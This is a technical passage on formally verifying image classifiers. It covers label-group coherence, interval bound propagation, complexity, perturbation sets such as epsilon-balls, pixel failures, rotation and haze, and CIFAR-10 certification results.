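Marzari and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a toy network with three inputs and five outputs. Marzari, in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, gives the weights. The hidden neurons are

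- h1 = max(0, 4·x1 − x2 + 2·x3)
- h2 = max(0, −2·x1 + 3·x2 − x3)
- h3 = max(0, x1 + 5·x3)

and the scores are

- s1 = 0.5·h1 − h2 + 0.1·h3 + 3.8
- s2 = 0.5·h1 + h2 + h3 + 3.5
- s3 = 0.1·h2 + 0.5·h3 + 3.4
- s4 = −0.5·h1 + 0.5·h2 − h3 − 2
- s5 = h1 + h2 + h3 + 3.2

The permitted groups are the safe group {2, 3, 5}, the tolerated group {1, 2, 3, 5} and L.

At first x1 and x2 range over [0, 1] and x3 over [0.8, 1]. Interval propagation puts h1 in [0.6, 6], h2 in [0, 2.2] and h3 in [4, 6]. Outputs 2 and 5 share the highest lower bound, 7.8. Outputs 1, 3 and 4 can score at most 7.4, 6.62 and −5.2, so K = {2, 5}. The smallest group that contains K is {2, 3, 5}, and the verdict is "safe".

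Marzari and colleagues then widen one input at a time by 0.8. The table gives the recomputed ranges. Its last column lists the outputs that have the highest score somewhere in the set, not counting ties.

| Input range widened | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | Candidates | Actual winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 to 7.4 | 7.8 to 14.7 | 5.4 to 6.62 | −11 to −5.2 | 7.8 to 17.4 | 2, 5 | 5 |
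| x3 to [0, 1] | 0.8 to 7.4 | 3.5 to 15.5 | 3.4 to 6.7 | −11 to −0.5 | 3.2 to 18.2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 5 |
| x1 to [0, 1.8] | 2.3 to 9.08 | 7.8 to 17.1 | 5.4 to 7.02 | −13.4 to −5.2 | 7.8 to 21.4 | 1, 2, 5 | 5 |
| x2 to [0, 1.8] | −0.4 to 7.4 | 7.5 to 17.1 | 5.4 to 6.86 | −11 to −3.7 | 7.2 to 19.8 | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |

Widening x3 lowers the highest lower bound to 3.5. Only output 4 has an upper bound below that, so K = {1, 2, 3, 5} and the verdict becomes "abstract safe". Output 1 can win, because when all three inputs are zero, the hidden neurons are also zero and the scores equal the constants 3.8, 3.5, 3.4, −2 and 3.2. An appendix to the paper gives s1 a different range for the same widened input, −3.6 to 3.2, which would eliminate output 1 and wrongly restore the verdict "safe".

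Output 3, by contrast, is a false candidate. The difference s3 − s2 equals −0.5·h1 − 0.9·h2 − 0.5·h3 − 0.1, which is always negative, so output 2 scores higher than output 3. The error is harmless here because every permitted group that contains outputs 1, 2 and 5 also contains output 3.

Widening x1 also produces the verdict "abstract safe", and Marzari and colleagues conclude that x1 and x3 affect the network's safety equally, but the exact scores do not support this. With x1 widened, s5 − s1 = 0.5·h1 + 2·h2 + 0.9·h3 − 0.6, which is at least 0.3 + 0 + 3.6 − 0.6 = 3.3, so output 1 never has the highest score. The procedure keeps output 1 as a candidate only because it bounds each score separately. A verifier that bounds score differences would return "safe" for x1 and "abstract safe" for x3. An "abstract safe" verdict therefore does not imply that the network ever leaves the safe group.

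For x2, the paper repeats the ranges of the original input. The corrected ranges give the same candidates, but only by a small margin, since output 1 can reach 7.4 and the threshold is 7.5.

### Abstract coherence implies coherence

Let B be a box of inputs, meaning one range per pixel value, that contains the perturbation set P(x). Let K be the candidate labels that a sound verifier computes for B. The classifier satisfies abstract coherence on B if

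ρ(K) ≠ L.

The paper's formal definition of the verification problem uses "is contained in" where it should use "is strictly contained in". Under the printed definition, every network would pass, because every group is contained in L. Marzari's thesis corrects this.

To prove that abstract coherence implies coherence, take any image z in P(x) and let i be its label. Write l and u for the lower and upper bounds on each score. Label i has the highest score at z, so for every other label j,

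uᵢ ≥ sᵢ(z) ≥ sⱼ(z) ≥ lⱼ.

Step 1 therefore cannot discard i, so R(x) ⊆ K. Because ρ is monotone, ρ(R(x)) ⊆ ρ(K), which is smaller than L, and the classifier is coherent at x.

The proof requires only that B contains P(x), so if a single box contains the perturbation sets of several images, one successful check certifies coherence at all of them.

Coherence depends only on the classifier, the groups and the perturbation set. Abstract coherence also depends on the verifier, so the same network can fail the check with interval bounds and pass it with tighter ones.

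### Why the converse fails

Marzari and colleagues show that coherence does not imply abstract coherence with a network of two inputs and three outputs:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + 2·x2) and h2 = max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2)
- s1 = 0.8·h1 + 0.3·h2
- s2 = −0.1·h1 − h2
- s3 = 0.5·h1 + 0.6·h2

The groups are {1}, {1, 2}, L and the empty set, so output 3 is unacceptable. The perturbation set contains only inputs with x1 = x2 = t, where 0 < t ≤ 1. For these inputs, h1 = 3t and h2 = 0, so the scores are 2.4t, −0.3t and 1.5t. Output 1 always has the highest score, so the network is coherent.

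A box-based verifier has to enclose the diagonal in the whole square, where each input ranges over [0, 1]. The scores then range from 0 to 3 for s1, −2.3 to 0 for s2 and 0 to 2.7 for s3. Outputs 1 and 3 are both candidates, and only L contains both, so abstract coherence fails.

The verifier's result for the square is correct, because output 3 exceeds output 1 wherever x1 is more than five times x2, which is a tenth of the square's area. At (1, 0), s3 is 1.7 and s1 is 1.4. Coherence itself therefore fails on the square. The example compares two different perturbation sets and shows that a box can include inputs that the requirement never covered.

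Loose score bounds can also make the converse fail when the perturbation set is a box. For example, if the same network takes x1 in [0, 1] and x2 in [0.3, 1], then x1 is never more than five times x2, so output 1 has the highest score everywhere and the network is coherent. But interval propagation puts s1 in [0.48, 2.73] and s3 in [0.3, 2.16]. These intervals overlap, so output 3 remains a candidate and abstract coherence fails. Splitting on the sign of 2·x1 − 3·x2 makes the proof succeed, because s1 − s3 is at least 0.18 in one case and at least 0.15 in the other.

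### The exact condition for one group

Removing labels one at a time is sufficient for a certificate but not necessary. The exact requirement for a group G, treating ties as failures, is this:

for every z in P(x), there is a label i in G such that sᵢ(z) > sⱼ(z) for every label j outside G.

The label i may differ from one image to the next. Suppose the perturbation set has just two images, and the tolerated group is {cat, dog}:

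| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second image | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |

The classifier labels the first image "cat" and the second "dog", and both labels are in the tolerated group. However, "car" scores higher than "dog" in the first image and higher than "cat" in the second. A verifier that compares labels in pairs over the whole set finds that the scores for "cat" and "dog" can each fall 0.5 below the score for "car", so it cannot rule out "car" even if its bounds are exact.

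The verifier bounds the group margin, which is the highest score inside G minus the highest score outside it. Here the margin is 1.5 for both images, so the group can be certified. The maximum over G is awkward for methods built on linear expressions, but they can often use an average instead. The higher of two scores is at least their average, so it is enough to show that the average of cat and dog always exceeds car. In this example the average is 2 and car is 1.5. Any other fixed weights are equally sound if they are nonnegative and sum to 1. Branch and bound can instead prove that cat scores higher than car on one part of the perturbation set and that dog scores higher than car on the rest.

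### Giving the condition to a standard verifier

Most verifiers read their problems in VNN-LIB, a text format that describes the allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, give it a formal grammar and meaning. A query is satisfiable if at least one input makes all its assertions true. Robustness concerns all inputs, so, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out, the analyst has to negate the requirement by hand. For a group G the negation is:

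there is a z in P(x) and a label j outside G such that sⱼ(z) ≥ sᵢ(z) for every i in G.

If cat, dog and car are outputs 0, 1 and 2, the output condition is

```
(assert (and (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,0])
             (>= Y[0,2] Y[0,1])))
```

An answer of "unsatisfiable" certifies the group, and a satisfying input is a counterexample. If several labels lie outside the group, each gets its own "and" clause, and an "or" joins the clauses. The query for the six animals in CIFAR-10 has four clauses, one per vehicle, each with six comparisons. The standard robustness query has nine clauses with one comparison each.

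It is easy to write "or" instead of "and" inside a clause by mistake. The query would then search for an image where car scores higher than cat or higher than dog. Both images in the example meet that condition, so the verifier would reject a group that should be certified.

Overlapping groups need separate queries. If a classifier labels an image "horse" and the analyst counts horses as both animals and vehicles, the image is coherent when it passes the query for either group. A single query that accepts any animal or vehicle would wrongly pass an image with some changed versions labeled "cat" and others labeled "truck", although no tolerated group contains both labels.

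A certificate also depends on how the verifier handles rounding. Roy and colleagues note that many solvers treat a network as a function on real numbers, although computers run it with rounded ones. Their new version of the format requires the analyst to explicitly permit the real-number treatment. When the group margin is close to zero, rounding could change the label despite the certificate.

### How hard is the problem?

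Marzari and colleagues state that their verification problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and NP-complete if it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Their argument combines two different problems.

The argument that the problem is in NP relies on the fact that interval or zonotope propagation takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most as a fixed power of the network's size. Finding the candidates and comparing them with a list of groups also takes polynomial time. For a fixed method of over-approximation, a computer can therefore carry out the whole check in polynomial time without a proof to guide it. Abstract coherence could then be NP-complete only if every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time.

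The cited evidence for hardness is the 2017 Reluplex result, which concerns the exact behaviour of a network. That result doesn't apply to a fixed over-approximation, which may leave the exact question unanswered.

Deciding whether the exact group condition holds is the hard problem, and its complexity is easiest to see by asking whether a counterexample exists. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some allowed input leads to an output that satisfies given linear conditions. They also repair the Reluplex proof, which relied on guessing an input without showing that it could be written in a reasonable number of digits. They instead guess which side of zero each ReLU's input falls on. With those sides fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program finds a suitable input or shows that none exists.

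The same argument covers groups. One guesses the outside label j along with the ReLU states, and the conditions sⱼ ≥ sᵢ are linear, so finding a counterexample to a group is in NP. Certifying the group is the complementary problem, so it is in coNP, the class where every "no" answer has a short proof. It is also coNP-complete, because a group with one label gives ordinary robustness, which *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) proves coNP-complete for ReLU networks and epsilon-balls. Larger groups are no easier to certify in the worst case, because adding a label whose score is always 1 below an existing member's doesn't change the answer.

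Strictly, it is the search for a counterexample that is NP-complete, though researchers often use the term for robustness verification itself. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) makes the same distinction and classes the question that α,β-CROWN answers as coNP-complete.

*Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verification is coNP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. But Sälzer and Lange show that it takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. For a verifier, only the undecided ReLUs count towards that limit.

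### Why coarser groups can reduce timeouts

Enlarging a group never lowers its margin, because the highest score inside the group cannot fall and the highest score outside cannot rise. So if a verifier has proved that the prediction stays in the smaller group on some part of the perturbation set, it also stays in the larger group there. A branch-and-bound verifier can therefore stop splitting earlier when it checks the larger group.

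In the five-output network with x1 widened, one interval pass leaves outputs 1, 2 and 5 as candidates. The verifier can stop there if the safe group is {1, 2, 3, 5}, which contains all three. To prove the safe group {2, 3, 5}, it must still eliminate output 1, by splitting or with better bounds. On a large network, that extra work can exhaust the time limit. In the CIFAR-10 test by Marzari and colleagues, at a radius of 2/255, timeouts fell from 12 images with single labels to 4 with labels grouped into animals and vehicles.

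Enlarging the tolerated group can cause a timeout. Suppose an attack quickly changes "cat" to "dog". Under standard robustness, this counts as a failure and the search ends. If the group contains all animals, "dog" is tolerated, so the verifier must find a perturbation that produces a vehicle label or prove that none does, and it may run out of time. Enlarging a group never invalidates a proof, but it can raise or lower the number of timeouts.

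Marzari and colleagues say that checking a hierarchy takes no more computation than standard verification, and possibly less. This is true when the verifier computes one candidate set and compares it with every level. If the analyst runs a separate query for each level, an image that is hard to verify at every level can use the full time limit on each query.

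## Which datasets and image changes are tested?

Most of the examples so far used epsilon-balls around CIFAR-10 photographs. Other datasets and perturbation sets raise different problems. A certificate covers only the changes in its perturbation set, so a classifier that is provably robust to faint noise may still fail when the camera tilts by five degrees.

### Datasets and their label hierarchies

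Most certification research uses these collections of labelled images:

| Dataset | Usual image size | Values per image | Labels | Label hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 10 digits | None |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 10 | None supplied, but animals and vehicles separate easily |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 100 | 20 groups of five |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64, colour | 12,288 | 200 | Inherited from ImageNet |
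| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 150,528 | 1,000 | Many levels |

MNIST contains handwritten digits in bright strokes on a black background. Its digits have no standard grouping, though an analyst could group 1 with 7 because they look alike.

ImageNet takes its labels from WordNet, a database that files each noun under more general ones, so a Norwich terrier is also a terrier, a dog, a mammal and an animal. More than 100 of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds, so many possible errors are minor, such as mistaking one breed for another. Label groups would therefore be most useful on ImageNet, which is also the hardest of these datasets to certify.

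### Why most certificates concern small images

Larger images usually need networks with more neurons per layer, and the time backsubstitution takes to bound a whole layer grows with the cube of that number. Each score also depends on more values that can change at once, which tends to loosen the bounds. In *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness*, Ruoss, Baader and colleagues computed linear bounds on the pixels of a deformed image in an average of 1.63 seconds for MNIST, 5.03 for CIFAR-10 and 236 for ImageNet.

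They left ImageNet out of their certification experiments for a different reason. A faster verifier would have had little to certify, because normally trained ImageNet networks were not provably robust, and adversarially trained ones, which learn from attacked images, had very low accuracy even on unaltered images.

By 2026 there were two ways to get further. One was to verify an ordinary network on a few chosen problems. Ladner and colleagues describe 18 such problems for VGG16 on ImageNet, ranging from changes to one randomly selected pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values.

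The other approach is to design the network so that certification takes little computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) build a network from layers that never increase the l2 distance between two inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the difference between two labels' scores can change by at most K times the l2 distance, then a lead of m over every other label certifies a radius of m/K. One run of the network gives m, and no search is needed.

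Their largest model has 2 billion parameters. It labels 57.0% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, and its verified robust accuracy is 41.2% at an l2 radius of 36/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1. A version trained for radius 1 labels 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and has a verified robust accuracy of 22.4%. At the smaller radius, a single pixel value can change by up to 36 steps on the 0-to-255 scale if no other value changes. If the change is spread evenly over the whole image, each value can change by less than a tenth of a step.

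### Epsilon-balls

The epsilon-ball around an image x contains every image y with

|y_p − x_p| ≤ ε for every pixel value p.

Each value can change independently, so a certificate covers any change within the limit, including faint noise, slight uniform brightening and patterns an attacker might compute. The radius is usually small. In the 2026 competition it was 1/255 for the vision transformers, and 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 steps for the traffic-sign networks. A certificate for 8 steps doesn't cover a uniform brightening of 20 steps, even though the picture looks almost the same.

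Brightening adds the same amount b to every pixel, y_p = x_p + b, so its perturbation set has one free parameter instead of thousands. Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, verified an aviation classifier against noise, brightness and contrast changes, and found it considerably more vulnerable to noise. Some of this is to be expected, because noise of up to ε includes every brightness shift of up to ε. They avoided nearly 60% of the calls to the verifier by reusing earlier results and by using the fact that a proof at one perturbation strength also holds at all lower strengths.

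### Why equal epsilons are not comparable

An epsilon means nothing without the scale of the pixel values. The same ε = 0.1 allows very different changes:

| Scale of pixel values | Change allowed, in steps out of 255 |
|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | 0.1 |
| 0 to 1, then divided by a standard deviation of 0.25 | 6.4 |
| −1 to 1 | 12.75 |
| 0 to 1 | 25.5 |

Even when pixel values are on the same scale, the same ε can have different effects on different datasets. Suppose an MNIST digit has strokes of value 1 on a background of 0. With ε = 0.1, every stroke pixel stays at 0.9 or above and every background pixel at 0.1 or below, so thresholding at 0.5 recovers the digit exactly. In a photograph of a cat with fur of brightness 0.5 against a wall of brightness 0.4, the same ε can darken the fur to 0.4 and brighten the wall to 0.5, which reverses the contrast between them.

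The l2 distance also depends on the number of pixels. Changing every value by 1/255 produces an l2 distance of 0.11 on MNIST, 0.22 on CIFAR-10 and 1.52 on ImageNet. A certificate for l2 radius 1 therefore covers all changes of up to 1/255 per value on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet.

### Changes to a few pixels

Here y may differ from x at no more than ρ positions, where ρ is the l0 radius, but the new values can be anything. Interval bounds are useless for this set because any pixel might change. Each pixel therefore needs its full range, and the smallest box around the set contains every possible image.

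Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, use a form of randomized smoothing instead. In general, randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. In their version, each copy keeps k randomly chosen pixels and hides the rest. Changing ρ pixels can affect a vote only if at least one of them is among the k that remain. For an image of d pixels the probability of that is at most

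Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels out of n. No label's expected share of the votes can change by more than Δ, so a label that starts with more than 0.5 + Δ keeps its majority.

For MNIST, with d = 784, k = 45 and ρ = 8 changed pixels, Δ is about 0.38, so the leading label needs more than 88% of the votes for an image to be certified. Over half of the test images meet this threshold, and the voting classifier labels about 97% of unaltered images correctly. At 12 changed pixels, Δ exceeds 0.5, so no image can be certified with this k. On ImageNet, the median certificate covers changes to 16 of about 50,000 pixels.

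These certificates hold for every choice of pixels and every new colour, but they apply to the voting classifier, not to the network whose outputs are counted as votes. The vote shares come from a sample, so there is a small probability, fixed in advance, that a certificate is wrong.

### Brightened patches

A patch is a block of neighbouring pixels Q. Brightening it by up to b gives

y_p = x_p + δ_p with 0 ≤ δ_p ≤ b for p in Q, and y_p = x_p elsewhere.

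Marzari and colleagues illustrate their road-sign example with a patch of this general kind, a local disturbance on part of the sign.

If the patch's position is fixed, the perturbation set is a box with few free values, which suits ordinary verifiers. *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018) gives an early robustness proof for a digit classifier with 400 inputs and 25 hidden neurons. In an image of a 2, each pixel in a 3 × 3 patch in the top-left corner could get brighter or darker by up to 0.5. After 512 bisections, the verifier proved that no such change alters the label. Changes to a 4 × 4 patch in the same corner can make the network classify the image as a 1.

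The proof covers only that corner. A 20 × 20 image has 18 × 18 = 324 positions for a 3 × 3 patch, and each needs its own proof.

### Pixels blacked out by a failing sensor

If J is the set of dead pixels, then y_p = 0 for p in J and y_p = x_p elsewhere. *KS(conf)* (2018), a method for detecting when a network is operating outside its normal conditions, also includes "hot" pixels stuck at 255. Its tests corrupt between 1% and 100% of the pixels, half black and half white.

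MNIST is a poor dataset for testing robustness to dead pixels, because most of each image is already black. *Strategies for Robust Image Classification* (2020) changed one to five random pixels and found that dead pixels barely affected accuracy on MNIST, while hot pixels lowered it by roughly 45%. On CIFAR, hot pixels were also the most harmful type, but they lowered accuracy by only about 6%.

A common shortcut is to check the classifier on one random pattern J, but passing this check doesn't prove robustness. Suppose an image has four pixels, all equal to 1, and a failed pixel becomes 0. The score for "cat" is 3·x1 + x2 + x3 + x4, and the score for "truck" is always 2.5. The cat score starts at 6. If pixels 2 and 3 fail, it falls to 4 and the label stays "cat". If pixels 1 and 2 fail, it falls to 2 and the label becomes "truck". Three of the six possible pairs include pixel 1, so the classifier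 passes a check on a random pair half the time, although it is not robust to the failure of two pixels.

If the set J of dead pixels is fixed and each is set to exactly zero, the perturbation set contains only the original image and one changed image, so running the network on both is enough to check robustness without a verifier. A verifier becomes useful if the pixels in J may take any value between zero and their original value, but its certificate still covers only changes to the pixels in J.

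An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion patterns of five dead pixels. Testing random patterns can help estimate how often the classifier fails, but a failure rate of one in a million would still leave 2.4 million patterns that cause failures. To cover every pattern, the verifier must treat the pattern as unknown. One way is to write y_p = (1 − b_p)·x_p, where each b_p is 0 or 1 and at most five of them are 1. An l0 certificate for five pixels also suffices, although it proves more than necessary.

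### Rotation and other geometric changes

A small rotation can move an edge across a pixel and turn it from black to white. An epsilon-ball large enough to contain the rotated image would also contain images that look nothing like it. Geometric certificates therefore use the angle θ as the free variable. To find the value at a point of the rotated image, one undoes the rotation and reads the original image there:

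y(u, v) = I(u·cos θ + v·sin θ, −u·sin θ + v·cos θ).

I(u, v) is the original image's value at (u, v), interpolated from the four nearest pixels, with u and v measured from the centre. The transformed image's value at (u, v) is the original's value at (u − a, v − b) for translation by (a, b), at (u/λ, v/λ) for scaling by λ, and at (u − m·v, v) for shearing by m.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, present Super-DeepG, which encloses each pixel value between two straight lines in θ. For the lower line it works as follows:

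1. Compute the pixel at a few sample angles and fit a line that lies on or below all of them.
2. Find a number L that bounds how fast the gap between pixel and line can change with the angle.
3. Divide the range of angles into small parts and measure the gap at each midpoint. Within a part of width w, the gap can fall below its midpoint value by at most L·w/2. Lower the line until no part can have a negative gap.

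For example, if the gap at a midpoint is 0.04, L is 0.1 per degree and the part is half a degree wide, the gap is at least 0.04 − 0.025 = 0.015 throughout that part. The third step ensures that the result is sound between the sampled angles. CROWN then propagates the lines through the network.

An older tool, DeepG, follows the same plan but solves an optimization problem for each pixel and refines the parts one at a time. Super-DeepG replaces both with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. For MNIST rotations this cut the time from 211 seconds per image to 0.40. The table gives its results on 100 test images per row:

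| Images | Change | Correct when unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, −30° to 30° | 98% | 98% |
| MNIST | Translation, −1 to 1 on each axis | 99% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation, −10° to 10° | 74% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, −1 to 1 | 79% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Shearing, −2 to 2 | 72% | 69% |

The scaling and shearing ranges are presumably percentages, since a scale factor of zero makes no sense. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images for rotations of up to 5° on a network that was not specially trained for rotation.

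The verifier splits each range into pieces and proves them separately. Increasing the piece size from 1° to 6° lowers the certified share for MNIST rotations from 98% to 86%, with the same network and angles. Each certificate covers every angle in the range, but not rotated images with added noise or a different kind of interpolation.

### Smooth spatial deformation

Ruoss and colleagues give each pixel its own displacement τ(i, j), so that y(i, j) = I((i, j) + τ(i, j)). The perturbation set contains the images in which no pixel moves further than δ and the displacements of neighbouring pixels differ by at most γ in each coordinate. A translation has γ = 0. Without the γ limit, neighbouring pixels can move in opposite directions and the image breaks up.

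For a small adversarially trained MNIST network and δ = 0.4 pixels, DeepPoly certified 6% of images with no limit on γ and 77% with γ = 0.001. A slower verifier that encodes the ReLUs exactly certified 89% and 99%, respectively. Most of DeepPoly's increase therefore came from tighter bounds rather than from the network being more robust to smooth deformations than to rough ones.

The smoothest setting, γ = 0.001, is also close to plain translation. Opposite corners of an MNIST image are 54 neighbouring steps apart, so their displacements differ by at most 0.054 pixels in each coordinate. Large rotations are far outside these limits, since turning an MNIST image by 30° moves its corners by about 10 pixels. Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialized methods for rotation.

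### Haze, contrast and blur

Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*, model three conditions that a camera might meet outdoors. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε now measures the strength of the effect:

- Haze mixes each pixel with a fog colour C: y_p = (1 − ε)·x_p + ε·C.
- Contrast pushes values away from the middle: y_p = (x_p − 0.5·ε)/(1 − ε), cut off at 0 and 1.
- Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. The weights follow a bell curve whose width is proportional to ε.

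DeepCert repeatedly halves an interval to find the strength at which the label changes. In its testing mode, it checks one strength at a time, so a correct answer at ε = 0.5 does not rule out an error at 0.3. In its formal mode, a complete verifier, Marabou, checks all strengths from zero up to a limit. Paterson and colleagues describe this mode for haze, whose formula is linear in ε for a given image and fog colour. The contrast formula could be handled similarly because, before the cut-off, it equals 0.5 + t·(x_p − 0.5), which is linear in t, where t = 1/(1 − ε).

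They compared two small traffic-sign networks on 30 images of one class. For each image they found the smallest epsilon-ball radius and the smallest amount of haze that caused an error. Three of the published cases are:

| Image | Network A, epsilon-ball | Network B, epsilon-ball | Network A, haze | Network B, haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.623 | 0.525 |
| 52 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.830 | 0.654 |
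| 114 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.451 | 0.225 |

Network B tolerates more pixel noise on images 4 and 52, but network A tolerates more haze on both. On image 114 they tolerate the same amount of pixel noise, but A tolerates twice as much haze. The epsilon-ball score, which measures tolerance to pixel noise, is therefore a poor guide to which network to use in fog. The haze certificate is also limited because it assumes one fog colour and uniform density, whereas real haze thickens with distance.

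### Changes in a generator's latent or concept space

Some changes, such as a different pose or plumage, have no simple pixel formula but can be described with an image generator. This is a network g that turns a list of numbers z, the latent code, into an image g(z). The perturbation set then contains g(z + δ) for every δ up to a given length.

Ladner and colleagues include 72 problems in which a generator that has learned to shear MNIST digits passes its output to a classifier. The generator's latent code controls the distortion, and a verifier can treat the generator and the classifier as one long network.

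Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, use randomized smoothing instead. They add random noise of standard deviation σ to the latent code and count the labels that result. If the leading label has probability p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certified l2 radius in latent space is

R = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.13.

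Their second perturbation set changes concepts, which are named attributes that an intermediate layer of the generator represents as present or absent. A perturbation flips up to Δ of them. For bird images they use 15 concepts, so a certificate for up to two flips covers 1 + 15 + 105 = 121 of the 32,768 possible combinations. The smoothing here flips each concept with a fixed probability.

The experiments compare a standard classifier with one that first predicts concepts and then derives the label from them. On the bird images, the standard classifier generally had larger certified radii in latent space. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten labels and 18 concepts, both classifiers were 100% accurate at every latent noise level, so there was no difference to compare.

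Both kinds of certificate apply to generated images, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the images on which the two classifiers agreed. A latent radius can be interpreted only with reference to its generator, because another generator could turn the same distance into a much larger visible change. Flipping a concept tests the intended attribute only to the extent that the generator changes that attribute and nothing else.

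### ImageNet-C and average-case robustness

All the certificates above concern the worst case, in which a single misclassified image in the perturbation set counts as failure. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures the average case. Its benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. The corruptions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression.

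For a test image x with true label t, the two measures are:

- Average case: the probability that f(c(x)) = t, for a randomly chosen image and corruption c.
- Worst case: the share of images for which f(y) = t for every y in P(x).

Suppose that, for every image, a classifier gives the right label at 99 of 100 equally likely angles and the wrong label at the other one. Its average-case accuracy is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero. Conversely, a classifier certified for ε = 1/255 on every image might fail whenever there is fog, because a foggy image lies far outside the ε-ball.

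ImageNet-C measures a classifier's errors relative to those of AlexNet, a 2012 network. The score for each corruption is the sum of the classifier's error rates over the five severities, divided by the same sum for AlexNet. The mean score over the 15 corruptions was 77% for ResNet-50, a standard network in 2019. On unaltered images, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet, so its relative advantage was smaller on corrupted images.

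A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier's label stays the same through a sequence of slightly changed images, whether or not the label is correct. This is closer to local robustness, but the benchmark checks only about 30 frames per sequence, so a label that stays the same across those frames may still change for images in between.

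## How robust are image classifiers when some wrong labels are tolerated?

In 2024, Giacobazzi and colleagues applied weakened forms of robustness to state-of-the-art image classifiers. Their definitions concern the labels that a network returns. A year later, Marzari and colleagues tested coherence on CIFAR-10 with the verifier α,β-CROWN, so each positive result certifies a whole epsilon-ball. At the larger of their two radii, they certified 54% of images with exact labels and 90% when the network only had to keep animals and vehicles apart. Part of that increase comes from easier verification, and random wrong labels could produce much of the rest.

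### The CIFAR-10 test

The test covers 50 images at radii of 1/255 and 2/255, with a limit of 100 seconds per image. Marzari and colleagues checked three levels of grouping:

- **Exact labels.** Every label is a group of its own, which gives ordinary local robustness.
- **Four categories.** Going by the category names, these are land vehicles (car, truck, horse), other vehicles (airplane, ship), mammals (cat, deer, dog, horse) and non-mammals (bird, frog).
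- **Two categories.** These are vehicles and animals, and horse again belongs to both.

The last column of the table gives the share of images that meet the requirement. Where the verifier timed out on some images, the column gives the lowest and highest possible share.

| Radius | Groups | Safe | Abstract safe | Unsafe | Timeout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | Exact labels | 46 | – | 4 | 0 | 92% |
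| 1/255 | Four categories | 46 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 96% |
| 1/255 | Two categories | 46 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2/255 | Exact labels | 27 | – | 11 | 12 | 54–78% |
| 2/255 | Four categories | 27 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 72–88% |
| 2/255 | Two categories | 27 | 18 | 1 | 4 | 90–98% |

The "safe" count is the same at every level of grouping, because it covers only the images whose label provably never changes.

At a radius of 1/255, the verifier reached a result for every image and found a label change on four. Two of these changes stay within one of the four categories. The other two cross categories but stay within animals or vehicles, as a change from "cat" to "frog" or from "car" to "ship" would. Marzari and colleagues conclude that the network "reliably distinguishes between animals and vehicles" at this radius.

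### How should a score treat timeouts?

At 2/255 the verifier timed out on 12 images with exact labels and on 4 with two categories. The lower end of each range in the table counts every timeout as a failure, and the upper end counts every timeout as a success. Only the images counted as successes in the lower end were certified. More computation could not raise the score above the upper end, because the verifier found actual counterexamples for all the remaining images.

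A third option is to exclude timeouts and divide by the number of decided images, which gives 27 of 38 (71%) for exact labels and 45 of 46 (98%) for two categories. This comparison is unfair because the two percentages describe different sets of images, and the excluded images are the ones that were hardest for the verifier.

Timeouts also make the gain from grouping harder to interpret. With two categories, the verifier certified 18 more images than with exact labels. With exact labels, it had refuted 11 images and timed out on 12, so at least 7 of the 18 must have been timeouts. The verifier had found no wrong label for those images, so the network may be locally robust there. If it is, grouping only made the proof easier, and there were no wrong labels to tolerate.

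By the same subtraction, at most 12 of the 18 images can come from the timeouts, so at least 6 come from the images that the verifier had refuted. The label does change on those images, but the change is tolerated under the groups.

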